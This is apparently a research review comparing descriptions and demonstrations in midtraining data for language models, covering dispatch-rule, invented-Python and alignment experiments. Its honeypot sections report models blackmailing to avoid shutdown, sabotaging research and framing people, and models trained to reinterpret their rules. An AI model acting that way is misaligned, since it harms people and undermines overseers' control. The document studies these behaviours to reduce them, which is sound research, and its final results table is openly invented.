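On one reading, GLM-4.5-Air kept most of its gain and Gemma lost most of its, while on the other the reverse was true. The filter reduced Gemma's gain by only 4 to 7 points on either reading.

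A difference that small could be due to chance, since most results in the paper come from a single training run. Four control versions of Gemma 3 27B, trained on different amounts of ordinary text and then on ambiguous chats, chose the Charter's crew between 26% and 43% of the time. Scores on the two untaught clauses may vary less, because those models were trained on chats that clearly followed the Charter, but the paper reports no repeated runs for that comparison.

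Baines and colleagues found a larger effect in Gemma 3 12B when they removed the worked examples of every clause. They trained the model on 50 million tokens of documents and then on ambiguous chats.

| Documents | Charter choices before the chats | Charter choices after the chats |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 7%, with 79% of replies unreadable | 22% |
| Charter, with worked examples | 38% | 65% |
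| Charter, qualitative only | 38% | 37% |

Worked examples raised the gain over the control from 15 points to 43. But the two Charter models had made the same share of Charter choices before the chats, so the worked examples seem to have affected what the model learned from the chats more than how well it could already apply the Charter. The ambiguous chats, which list crews and then give a choice, look much like worked examples, so a model that had read many Charter cases might treat them as more of those cases. The model that had not read such cases moved towards the cheapest crew, choosing it 16% of the time before the chats and 57% afterwards.

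Removing worked examples from the profit documents made almost no difference. After the ambiguous chats, the model chose the cheapest crew 81% of the time when the documents had examples and 79% when they didn't, compared with 69% for the control. Adding up quotes and picking the lowest is a familiar skill, so the model may not have needed examples. The control's high score also left less room for improvement. The result fits the view that a description's effect depends on what the model can already do, though the experiment was not designed to test it.

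### What the filter removed

For each document, a language model received a topic, such as the deferral tie-break, and an instruction to treat it either through a worked case or qualitatively. Baines and colleagues used that instruction to decide which documents to remove, rather than what the documents contained.

The instruction for qualitative documents told the writer not to take a set of crews through the procedure to a selection, but it allowed short illustrations, such as "a boundary shown with one number". A second model, which checked the finished documents, was instructed not to reject them for such illustrations. The sample prompt also told the writer to prefer specific events and records to explanations of policy.

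The paper prints two memos on the deferral tie-break to show the difference. In the worked memo, four crews are tied on runs this year and on time since their last run, but they have four, three, two and one deferrals. A clerk has wrongly given the run to a crew with a low registry number, and the memo corrects this by naming the crew with four deferrals.

The qualitative memo describes two crews, Nettlewave and Pinewake, that are also tied on runs and waiting time. Nettlewave has three deferrals and Pinewake one, and the memo states that the higher figure takes precedence. The reader can easily infer that Nettlewave gets the run, although the memo doesn't state it. The memo is meant to illustrate the text that replaced the worked examples, and it concerns one of the two clauses under test. One memo cannot show how often that text implied a worked example in this way, but a memo chosen to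 illustrate the contrast is unlikely to be among the worst cases.

The worked examples that stayed in the corpus could also reveal something about the untaught clauses, because the writers had to make crews tie on every criterion before the one that decided the case. A worked example about registry rank, for instance, has crews tied on deferrals. This shows the model where deferrals come in the order, but not whether more or fewer is better.

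### How leaks affect the estimate

If leaked cases help a model learn the rules, the filtered documents did better than pure descriptions would have, so the experiment understates how much examples contribute.

A rough calculation for Gemma 3 12B shows how few leaks would matter. Suppose that half the standard documents are worked and that a fraction q of the qualitative ones contain a case as useful as a worked example. Filtering lowers the share of documents with a case from (1 + q)/2 to q, a drop of (1 − q)/2, and costs 28 points of the gain. If the gain from cases is proportional to their share, the leaked cases account for

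28 × q ÷ ((1 − q)/2) = 56q/(1 − q)

points of the 15 that remained. With q at 0.1, that is about 6 points. With q at 0.21, it is all 15, and the descriptions by themselves did nothing.

The gain is probably not proportional, because early examples are likely to teach a model more than later ones. With standard documents, the same model made 39% Charter choices after 5 million tokens, about as many as after 50 million tokens of qualitative text. The control for the 5-million-token run scored 29%, so the gain from that run was 10 points. A small share of leaked cases could therefore explain more of the remaining effect than the formula suggests. But a passing mention of two crews may teach much less than a full case, and if leaked cases teach nothing, they do not bias the result.

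Other features of the filter could bias the estimate in the opposite direction. The worked memo explains the tie-break in general terms as well as applying it, so removing it also removes a description, and the replacement text may state the rule less clearly. Removing worked documents for every clause also cut the number of combinations of topic and treatment from 24 to 12, and earlier experiments found that models learn more from varied documents. Some of the 28 points may therefore be due to less clear or less varied text. Counting the cases in a sample of qualitative documents would at least give a value for q.

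### Whether a general text can avoid instances

A short text can state a rule without giving an example. The summary of the Charter that the writers received states every clause without mentioning a particular crew, just as "Zibble doubles its input and adds three" mentions no particular input. Avoiding examples is harder across tens of thousands of varied documents, especially when they include incident reports, logbooks and newspaper articles, which are normally about particular events.

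Descriptive documents can contain instances in the form of hypothetical cases. One blog post from the profit documents, labelled qualitative, describes a hypothetical 14-day voyage with 12 sailors. It explains that a crew charging four coins more per sailor per day could still be cheaper overall if its other fees were low. A reader can calculate that the higher rate adds 4 × 12 × 14 = 672 coins, so the other fees would have to be lower by more than that. Nobody in the post chooses a crew, but the passage applies the rule to particular figures.

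Accounts of what people did are harder to classify. A post about the Charter, also labelled qualitative, recounts how auditors corrected some crews' records and then checked each criterion in order. It shows people following the procedure but gives no result. Warnings can also imply an example. The qualitative memo objects to clerks who skip from waiting time straight to registry rank, which suggests both the mistake and the correct choice.

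One usable way to test whether a document contains examples is to check whether a reader could extract a particular input and its correct output from it. The memo about Nettlewave contains such a pair, but the summary of the Charter does not. The auditors' story shows the order in which to apply the rules but gives no output, so it would count as having no examples. A researcher who thinks that order is part of the behaviour would need a stricter test.

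### The effect that remained

The 15-point gain that remained in Gemma 3 12B is not obviously due to chance, since the model with qualitative documents scored 37% and its four control versions scored between 18% and 29%. The gain could mean that descriptions work without examples, but it could also come from the leaks, so the experiment does not settle whether documents work only because of their examples.

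Worked examples might also have helped because they resemble the test, which has little to do with their being examples. Like the test, they contain lists of crews and figures, while qualitative documents mostly contain prose. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* reports that midtraining helps more as its data come closer to the target data. If so, the filter reduced the gain by making the documents less like the test.

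Descriptions can also be made more similar to a test without adding examples. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, illustrates this in its notes, *practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*. A statement that European regulators prefer defensive programming may have no effect when a model rewrites a program in TypeScript. The model is more likely to recall a statement that European rules require a certain kind of error handling when rewriting TypeScript services. Both statements are general rules. The notes report large improvements in recall from changes like this in some experiments, but give no figures. For the dispatch task, a comparable control would be documents full of crew records that never indicate which crew should get the run.

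The results also come mainly from one invented task and a few families of models. The documents had no effect on Gemma 3 4B. Baines and colleagues reproduced an earlier midtraining study on six models and two values, and tested whether documents and later fine-tuning had more effect together than the sum of their separate effects. The combined effect was clearly larger than the sum in six of the twelve cases, marginally larger in one, and not significantly larger in the other five. Removing worked examples could easily matter more in some models than in others.

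### Python 4

The paper's other task tested eight rules of Python 4, the invented dialect of Python. The later coding exercises used four of these, such as ending each line with two semicolons. The other four, such as writing AND in capitals and using underscores in large numbers, appeared only in documents. For each rule, the researchers wrote problems that called for that rule alone. The table shows how often models used the four rules that appeared only in documents.

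| Model | No exercises | 256 exercises | 1,024 exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B, 22 million tokens of documents | 47.7% | 25.2% | 9.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B, 56 million tokens | 59.6% | 59.2% | 24.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 200 million tokens | 74.6% | 67.8% | 49.6% |

Control models almost never used these rules, so the documents must have taught them. But the documents included some examples along with the descriptions. One is a scientist's notebook that contains the number 10_000, written with an underscore as the rule requires. Baines and colleagues did not remove such examples here, so the high scores before the exercises do not show what descriptions can do alone.

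The later fall surprised the researchers. One possible reason is that the exercises left out any problem whose model solution used one of the four rules. A model could have learned from this that Python 4 programs do not use those rules, even though the exercises never broke them. In that case, the fall would be weak evidence about how well the documents had taught the rules.

Models got better at ordinary coding problems whose reference solutions used the four rules, but mostly by working around the rules, for example by multiplying matrices with nested lists instead of the new operator. Checking only whether the programs worked would have suggested that the documents had taught the models to use the rules, when the models were mostly avoiding them.

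### Other studies of midtraining documents

Several other studies chose or varied the content of midtraining documents, though none described here isolates the effect of examples. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) used only documents built around particular cases. One version of a model about the size of o4-mini trained on roughly 340 million tokens of articles, stories and plot summaries in which an AI faces a choice and acts well. Another version trained on documents in which the AI acts badly, and a third skipped midtraining. All three then received reasoning training but no safety training.

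On multiple-choice questions like the scenarios in the documents, the model trained on examples of good conduct scored highest and the one trained on examples of bad conduct scored lowest, as expected. In more realistic conversations, the two sets of documents mostly had similar effects, and both models scored at least as well as the one trained on neither set. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. If the models had been copying the conduct in the documents, the bad examples should have made them behave worse. OpenAI suggests instead that both sets made the topic of alignment more salient. These documents were full of examples, so weak results from midtraining need not be due to a lack of them.

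*Alignment Pretraining*, which supplied those documents, also tested general fiction about well-behaved AIs. The paper suggests that its 6.9-billion-parameter models may have been too small to generalise from good conduct in low-stakes stories to the high-stakes situations in the test. This comparison varied the kind of example, not whether the documents contained examples. Baines and colleagues report that Cho and colleagues (2026) found that midtraining on a constitution helped in several settings, but less when a model had to resist pressure.

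Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) gives some support to the idea that examples matter. It describes an attempt to give Gemini 3 Flash a list of good traits. Early versions could recall the traits better after midtraining but did not reliably show them in conversation. The more successful documents followed a plan that specified a trait, what Gemini did as a result, and why that action showed the trait, so each document contained an example of the trait in action. But the team also made other changes, such as stricter checks for realism and a fuller account of how to weigh traits against each other. They did not test each change comprehensively, so the improvement may have had other causes.

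Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, had more success with behaviours that appeared only in documents. They trained models on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 documents about an invented character with two traits. One character, Acaciawl, loves owls and acacia trees. They then trained the models on chats that showed just one of the traits, such as naming the owl as a favourite animal. Across three characters and two models, the other trait appeared in 23% to 93% of responses to relevant questions. It never appeared after training on the documents alone or the chats alone. When the chats taught a different preference, such as liking cats or eagles, it appeared in at most 10% of responses.

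This looks better than the 53% and 37% for the Charter's untaught clauses, but the behaviours are much easier. Naming a favourite tree requires only one word, which the documents supply, whereas applying the deferral tie-break requires comparing several crews. The documents also included encyclopaedia articles and stories about the character, so they may have contained examples of each trait.

Another experiment by Hahm and colleagues is harder to explain by copied examples. They added documents about a second character, who shared one trait with the first and had a new one. In one set of characters, the first explains science in the style of a rubber duck and discourages human friendships, while the second discourages friendships and recommends whisky. After chats that taught only the rubber-duck style, the model recommended whisky in 64% of responses to relevant questions. The figures for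 the other two sets were 71% and 100%. A language model had checked that no document described the taught trait and the second character's new trait together. Stories may have shown each trait separately, but none showed both, so the model must have linked them through the trait the characters shared.

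## Whether demonstrations work because they contain stated reasons

A chat that shows good conduct can also state the rule behind it, just as a document about a rule can contain examples. An assistant that declines to blackmail someone may add that threatening people is wrong, and a model trained on the chat learns to write both the refusal and the principle. If the training improves the model's conduct, the improvement may come partly from the principle. Kutasov and colleagues go further and conclude from their experiments that "the reasons matter more than the actions".

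### Transcripts of an assistant declining a temptation

The tests were honeypots, fictional scenarios that give an AI agent a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, the agent is about to be shut down and could stop this by threatening to reveal an affair. Another tempts it to sabotage research, and the third tempts it to frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across the three.

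To reduce this, the researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of similar scenarios and sampled the model's responses. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which a judge model found that the assistant had not given in to the temptation. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate only to 15%, although each showed the right behaviour in a situation much like the test.

For other versions of the data, they added instructions to the system prompt when generating the responses, then deleted them before training, as in context distillation. The best instructions told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to oppose deception, and to argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. The resulting responses discussed the assistant's ethics and values more often, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%.

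| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | None | 22% |
| Honeypots declined, ordinary responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots declined, responses written under the best added prompt | About 29 million | About 3% |
| The same method with more data | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewrite | Not given | 19% |

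### What the comparison held fixed

The assistant resisted the temptation in both sets of honeypot transcripts, so that choice alone cannot explain the extra improvement. But the responses also differed in ways other than their stated reasons.

| Feature | Same in both sets? |
|---|---|
| Model trained | Yes |
| Pool of scenarios | Yes, though the filter may have kept different ones |
| Assistant declines the temptation | Yes |
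| Number of transcripts | Yes, in a repeat of some runs with exactly 8,000 each |
| Length, wording and quality of responses | No |
| What the assistant does instead | No |
| Prompt used to generate the responses | No |

The post prints an excerpt from each set. In the ordinary set, an assistant that assesses damage to ships refuses to sabotage a rival system because this "would compromise my integrity". Even this refusal includes a short reason, so the sets differ in how much ethical reasoning they contain. In the other set, the assistant states that it is "explicitly opposed to deception", which nearly repeats the deleted prompt. It also plans to document the situation, object to the criteria for the decision and use the proper channels. A model could learn a lesson about actions from this plan, namely that an agent under pressure has something legitimate to do.

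According to the longer account of this work, Kutasov and colleagues produced the better transcripts by generating new responses under the added prompt, so any part of the text could have changed. Their shorter account describes this as "rewriting the responses" to include deliberation, and a rewrite could have left most of each response unchanged.

The model also already tended to give the ordinary responses. Suppose it declined 78% of the time in every training scenario, as it did on average in the tests. A model that learned perfectly from the filtered responses would stop giving in, and the probability of each remaining response would rise by a factor of 1/0.78, or 1.28. Its loss would fall by only ln 1.28 = 0.25 nats per response. A response written under another prompt contains wording that the model would be less likely to choose without that prompt. If training raised the probability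 of ten such tokens from 0.1 to 0.5, the loss would fall by 10 × ln 5 = 16.1 nats. The better transcripts may therefore have changed the model more because it was less likely to produce their wording, whether or not that wording stated reasons. Training on responses written under an added prompt about tone, with no ethical content, would test this explanation.

The comparison also can't show that reasons matter more than actions, because it never varies the action. Testing this would require transcripts in which the assistant reasons well and then gives in to temptation, or gives reasons without being tempted itself.

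### Advice to users who face a dilemma

The advice dataset comes close to the latter. In these chats, the user, rather than the assistant, could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant advises them. Kutasov and colleagues found that 3 million tokens of advice improved the model as much as about 85 million tokens of honeypots. The post's introduction gives the resulting rate as zero, but a later figure implies about 1%. The model trained on advice also did better than both honeypot-trained models on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour.

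That assessment matters because training close to a test can improve the score without changing much else. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included honeypots, almost never chose blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on honeypots.

To write the advice, Claude drafted scenarios from sections of its constitution, then wrote and revised the user's message. It answered that message under a prompt that encouraged responses in line with the constitution. Finally, it reread the whole chat alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit that section better. Leaving out the revision of the user's message raised misbehaviour to 2%, within the margin of error. Leaving out the final rewrite raised it to 19%, close to the original model's 22%.

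The benefit of the rewrite is harder to explain if stated reasons are enough. The answers before the rewrite were already advice about ethical problems, written under a prompt based on the constitution, so many of them presumably gave reasons. The rewrite could have improved the reasons, changed the recommendation or made the answer better in some other way. The researchers attribute the benefit to quality, which could include all of these.

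One randomly chosen chat shows why "demonstration" fits this dataset poorly. A security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. The current limit is 10%, and the architect is considering 20% or 25%. The assistant declines to name a number because such a consequential decision should involve operations staff, executives and possibly regulators. It then suggests faster approval procedures and different limits for reversible and irreversible measures.

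The chat format makes this example a demonstration, and it does show the assistant giving principled advice. But it doesn't show an agent refraining from blackmail, which is the behaviour tested. Its relevance to that behaviour comes mainly from a principle about who should make important decisions, so its content is largely a description. The assistant's refusal to choose the limit itself is at most a mild instance of the restraint that the honeypots test.

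A chat in which an assistant states a principle is also a demonstration of an assistant stating a principle. The advice result can therefore support opposite conclusions. A small set of descriptions did better than a much larger set of demonstrations if the chats count as descriptions of ethical conduct, but the best data in the experiment consisted of demonstrations if they count as demonstrations of ethical reasoning.

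Specifying the test behaviour settles only part of this, because models in the honeypots often write out their reasoning before they act. In one excerpt from before the training, a model calls blackmail "an ethical gray area" and favours using the affair as leverage. In an excerpt from after training on advice, a model considers five options, rejects blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethics and accepts the shutdown. The advice chats demonstrate this kind of reasoning but not the choice that follows it. Training could have taught the model to write such reasoning, which then led it to the better choice. (The researchers had turned off the model's separate thinking mode in the training data, so the reasons were part of the visible answer.)

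### From stating a principle to acting on it

A forum post describes an experiment testing whether training a model to state that something is wrong makes it refuse to help with that thing. The experimenter fine-tuned a pretrained Mistral model with 12 billion parameters on 6,000 questions and answers. Ordinary answers made up 45% of the data, and in another 45% the assistant answered as a believing Catholic, for instance on whether abortion is always wrong. The remaining 10% were refusals for reasons such as an unclear question or a lack of current information. None of the 6,000 answers refused a request on moral grounds.

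The model then refused about 80% of roughly 40 requests that conflicted with Catholic ethics, but only 8% of 40 requests meant to be unrelated. When the experimenter left out the non-moral refusals, the model refused only 17% of the conflicting requests and deflected about the same share. So the stated beliefs influenced which requests the model refused, but it refused reliably only if it had also seen examples of an assistant refusing.

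Pretraining text contains many Catholics who refuse to do things, and the model may have imitated them. To make this less likely, the experimenter invented a religion that reveres grass and forbids bread made from a single grain. After training on about 12,000 examples, again including non-moral refusals, the model refused about 60% of requests that conflicted with the religion's teachings. This is fairly good evidence that learning to state a principle, even an unfamiliar one, can change other conduct. But the post presents the results as preliminary, and a language model judged the refusals.

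A model can also judge an action to be wrong and take it anyway. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested models on 248 scenarios, separately asking what a person in the story should do and casting the model as that person. In one scenario, a hospital administrator could secure a bonus that pays for three jobs by reporting an average emergency-room wait of 29 minutes instead of the true 38. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that the administrator should report the true figure, but in the administrator's role it entered 29 in 20 of 32 attempts.

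Across the screened scenarios, this model took the action it had judged wrong about one time in five. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar gap, but the test detected no gap in Tulu 3, which another developer trained from the same pretrained weights. Training a model to state good principles may therefore be enough to make it act on them under one training recipe but not under another. When the two models with a gap reasoned about the stakes before acting, their choices were closer to their own judgments than when they did a non-moral writing task of the same length. This fits the explanation that advice training works by leading a model to reason before it acts, though Reblitz-Richardson varied the prompts and did not train models on advice.

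### Stories and constitutional documents

Kutasov and colleagues also looked for ways to teach reasons outside chats. They suspected that a model in a honeypot treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as a science fiction writer would. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

They therefore trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, then on ordinary chats. None of the stories was written to resemble the honeypots, yet misbehaviour fell significantly. A larger mixture of stories and documents about the constitution lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures are not comparable with the earlier 22%, which is a finished assistant's average over three tests.

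The researchers say they used fiction because a story can narrate both what a character does and why, including thoughts the character would never say aloud. In a later set of about 12,000 stories, the narration showed AIs setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Documents about the constitution could also mix descriptions and demonstrations, since the instructions for writing them allowed quotations from Claude and sample conversations.

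The fall from 65% to 19% therefore can't be attributed to reasons alone or to examples alone. A useful comparison would keep each story's events and remove the narration of motives. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

The documents that OpenAI used for midtraining showed an AI acting well or badly, and in both cases they also gave its reasons for avoiding the alternative. The model trained on good conduct did better than the one trained on bad conduct in the blackmail test, but worse on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. The explanations were evidently not enough to make models consistently follow the conduct in the documents.

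Kutasov and colleagues offer some evidence that their models did more than memorise the constitution. Models that recalled it better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less often. But the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could have independently improved their recall, their answers and their blackmail rates. Models also gave different answers when asked what they think than when asked what Claude thinks, so they had not fully applied the description to themselves.

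The post also says that its tests cover a finite set of scenarios, that most of the experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and that other developers' models might respond differently. The researchers don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards.

### Experiments that separate reasons from actions

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated the statement of refusal from the reason for it. They took 256 harmful requests and edited the replies to contain a statement such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", the reason for refusing, or both, changing the wording as little as possible. They fine-tuned pretrained models on these replies and 1,024 ordinary ones. The tests included harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B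 on two sets of each kind of request.

| Replies to harmful requests in training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 3% and 2% | 48% and 44% |
| Refusal and reason | 2% and 2% | 39% and 41% |
| Reason only | 2% and 6% | 71% and 60% |
| Reason only, one sentence | 2% and 5% | 74% and 65% |
| "Thank you for asking!" and reason | 2% and 4% | 44% and 46% |

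Training on reasons alone made the model much better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. A single sentence worked as well, so length does not explain the improvement. But adding a reason to the refusal did not help. A polite opening unrelated to refusing also removed most of the benefit, which suggests that the main problem was a fixed opening phrase rather than the lack of a reason.

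The content of the reasons had some effect. When the reasons named the requested act, such as counterfeiting, the model answered 80% and 72% of the harmless requests, compared with 66% and 60% when they referred only to "this kind of behavior". It also answered slightly more of the harmful requests when the reasons named the act.

The demonstration still contained the action even after these edits. A reply that explains why counterfeiting is illegal and gives no instructions still withholds help. The same sentence describes a rule and serves as the refusal, much as "Zibble(4) = 11" both states a fact and gives an instance.

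In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) wrote three constitutions for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. All three had the same five rules, including honesty and avoiding harm, and differed only in the reasons for them. One gave no reasons, one said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived four of the rules from loyalty to America. The researchers trained a separate model for each constitution, using documents, sample answers and reinforcement learning based on it. When asked about their preferences, the models that had been taught reasons gave those reasons.

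Later reinforcement learning rewarded the models for breaking the rules. All three learned to answer harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems at about the same rate, and produced similar arguments that their rule against harm did not apply. Khursheed and colleagues contrast this with *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), which found that explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret those rules. Before the reinforcement learning, the model with value-based reasons did slightly better than the other two on a test of harmful actions by agents, but this comparison used only one model per constitution.

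These results weaken the general claim that adding reasons makes rules work better, though they don't refute the findings about Claude. The study used one fairly small model, and the reasons it gave may have been poor. Its reason for avoiding harm was that the world needs to trust American AI, which gives a model little basis for refusing a request that nobody else will see.

A demonstration may also convey a belief without stating it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten models on brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions came from one of six beliefs about oneself, such as being incapable or lovable. Words naming a belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies.

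The models then answered a questionnaire that offered six replies to each question, one for each belief. On kinds of question absent from training, they chose the reply that matched their trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, up from 16.7%. These kinds of question included direct statements of the belief, ways of coping, and ways of explaining events. When asked factual questions they could answer, models trained on reactions based on the belief of being incapable also said "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief.

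Wu and colleagues tested whether a few revealing sentences were responsible for the effect by training a Llama model on only the half of the reactions from which the belief was hardest to infer. The overall effect was smaller, but it spread to the other kinds of question in about the same proportion. Removing explicit reasons from demonstrations would therefore not guarantee that a model learns only the actions they show.

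## How to test the contrast without assuming the answer

Documents can contain examples and sample chats can state principles, so many training texts could count as either descriptions or demonstrations. A researcher who already knows which texts worked may label the ambiguous ones to fit a claim such as "demonstrations work better than descriptions." The claim then appears true whatever the experiment found.

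### Definitions that depend on the results

If we define a description as a text that a model has to reason from, the claim that models need out-of-context reasoning to use descriptions can't be false, because any text a model used without reasoning would not count as a description. The label would also change with the question. "Zibble(4) = 11" would be a demonstration when a user asks for Zibble of 4, but a description when the user asks for Zibble of 10.

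Defining demonstrations can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a researcher trains a separate model on each of ten texts and labels the five that most improved the answers as demonstrations, because they seem to have acted on the behaviour directly. The other five are labelled descriptions. Demonstrations would then score higher than descriptions even if all ten texts were identical and the differences were due to chance.

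Defining distance by how well training transferred has the same problem, because the claim that nearer texts transfer better would only restate the transfer scores. Researchers can avoid this by computing a measure such as gradient similarity before training, then testing its predictions on functions they did not use to choose the measure.

Researchers can avoid assuming the answer by choosing the test behaviour first, then classifying texts by a written rule that uses neither training results nor test scores. If the test isn't chosen in advance, a researcher whose model can state Zibble's rule but not apply it might decide afterwards that stating the rule was the aim.

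Evaluations of language models often have a related weakness. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about what it is meant to measure. About 78% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were for ideas with no agreed meaning. They recommend writing a precise working definition before building a test.

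### A labelling rule

For Zibble, two questions about each passage are enough to label its content:

- Could a reader take from it a particular input and the correct output?
- Does it specify the output for inputs that it doesn't mention?

A passage is a case if only the first answer is yes, and a rule if only the second is. It can also be both or neither. "Zibble(4) = 11" is a case, and the source code is a rule. The worked example and the memo about Nettlewave and Pinewake are each both a case and a rule. "Rule" and "case" refer only to content here, so a researcher can record format and loss mask separately.

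Researchers should label passages as well as whole documents. A 600-token article with one 30-token case would probably be labelled a rule if it had only one label, yet 10,000 such articles contain 10,000 cases. Counting labelled passages would reveal these cases even when a label based on the writer's instructions misses them.

People or models can apply the two questions, as long as they don't know which texts improved the scores. A model that applies them should not be the one trained in the experiment, because that training might affect its labels. Comparing a model's labels with a sample of human labels can show how reliable they are. For example, Bean and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to screen articles and checked it against 50 that people had labelled.

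Two people should label some of the same passages independently, so that the researcher can calculate how far they agree beyond chance. One such statistic, the Brennan–Prediger kappa, is

κ = (observed agreement − 1/q) / (1 − 1/q),

where q is the number of possible labels. With four labels and 85% agreement, κ is (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.80. The expert reviewers in the benchmark study averaged 0.524 on 46 papers that two of them had read. On a question with four options, that would mean agreeing about 64% of the time. If careful readers of the Zibble texts did no better, either the questions would be unclear or the distinction itself would be.

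Even if readers agree on the labels, the labels may not pick out content. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two further checks, which it traces to the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl. Measures of the same thing should agree (convergent validity), and they should be distinguishable from measures of other things (discriminant validity). A second set of questions about rules and cases should therefore produce much the same labels, and those labels should not simply track format. If every rule in a corpus is in an article and every case is in a chat, the content and format labels match exactly, and no analysis of the results can separate their effects.

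### Matched texts

A fair comparison needs texts from which a reader could derive the same answers. A list of cases alone fits many rules, so researchers can use only functions that multiply the input by one whole number and add another, and teach every model this restriction in a shared first stage. "Zibble(4) = 11" and "Zibble(9) = 21" then imply the rule. The output rises by 10 when the input rises by 5, so the multiplier is 2, and the number added is 11 − 2 × 4 = 3.

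The experiment would need many such functions, with names that reveal nothing about them. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave each of 19 functions a random six-letter name. As a baseline, they scored the model on one function's correct answer when the prompt named a different function. A model that had only learned which answers were common would score as well with the wrong name as with the right one.

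Total tokens, scored tokens and wording overlap with the test each need their own matched comparison, because matching one can make another unequal. Adding filler to a short rule equalises total tokens but also adds scored tokens if training scores the whole text. To match overlap, researchers can phrase the test in a way that no training text uses, such as "I put 10 into Zibble. What comes out?" If an advantage for cases disappears only in the comparison that matches overlap, the overlap probably caused it.

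### Controls and choice of test inputs

Training more models on control texts shows whether a model uses what a rule states. The answers below are for Zibble of 10, which is 23 under the true rule.

| Control | Training text | Result if the model uses the stated rule |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Ordinary text only | 23 is no more common than chance |
| False rule | "Zibble triples its input and subtracts one" | The answer moves to 29 |
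| Unrelated rule | "Quarn doubles its input and adds three" | 23 does not become more common |
| Key words alone | "Zibble, three, input, adds, doubles" | 23 is no more common than 26 |

The false rule tests whether answers follow the content of a statement, much as Meinke and Evans did with opposing descriptions. The unrelated rule would reveal any general habit of doubling and adding three. The key words don't specify which operation comes first. Doubling first gives 23 and adding first gives 26, so a model that favoured 23 after training on the word list would have got the order from something other than the list.

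Zibble of 7 would be a poor test here, because the false rule and adding before doubling both give 20. Baines and colleagues had a similar problem in an early version of their dispatch task. The Charter did not always settle which crew should get a run, and models then fell back on the cheapest remaining candidate, so the two motives overlapped. The researchers found this by running tests on a midtrained model. They recommend writing down tests of easy cases in advance, like programmers' unit tests.

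They also recommend checking what a model tends to do before training. In the final version of the task, they set the price ranges so that the control model chose each motive about equally often. For Zibble, a researcher could ask the untrained model for each function's output and drop any function that it often gets right.

A low score can also have causes unrelated to the training text. Bean and colleagues advise separately testing any skill that a benchmark requires but isn't meant to measure. To do this, the researcher could put Zibble's rule in the prompt and ask for Zibble of 10. A model that still fails has trouble with the arithmetic or the answer format, so its failure without the rule in the prompt is weak evidence of what it learned from training.

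### An experiment with eight cells

The main experiment varies content, format and scoring independently. Content is either a rule or cases, format is either a document or a chat, and scoring covers either every token or only the final span. Each combination is used to train a separate copy of the same starting model.

| Content and format | Training text | Final span |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in a document | A catalogue entry: "Zibble doubles its input and adds three" | "doubles its input and adds three" |
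| Rule in a chat | A user asks what Zibble does, and the assistant gives the same sentence | "doubles its input and adds three" |
| Cases in documents | Separate entries: "Zibble(4) = 11" and "Zibble(9) = 21" | "11" and "21" |
| Cases in chats | Users ask for Zibble of 4 and of 9, and the assistant answers | "11" and "21" |

Each row appears twice in the experiment, once with every token scored and once with only the final span scored. The name comes before the rule or the output in every row, so word order cannot explain a difference in the results.

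All eight models are then tested on three tasks: stating Zibble's rule, computing Zibble of 10 for a user in a chat, and completing "Zibble(10) =" in a document.

### Main effects and interactions

The following percentages are invented. They show how often each model computes the right output in a chat.

| Training text | All tokens scored | Final span scored |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in a document | 40 | 36 |
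| Rule in a chat | 46 | 42 |
| Cases in documents | 30 | 26 |
| Cases in chats | 64 | 60 |

A main effect is the average difference one factor makes across all settings of the others. The four models trained on cases average 45% and the four trained on rules average 41%, so the main effect of content is 4 points in favour of cases. Models trained on chats average 53% and those trained on documents average 33%, a difference of 20 points. Scoring every token adds 4 points.

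The effect of content is small on average because its direction depends on format. Rules beat cases by 10 points in documents, but cases beat rules by 18 points in chats, so neither works better in both formats. The interaction, which is the difference between these two effects, is large at 28 points.

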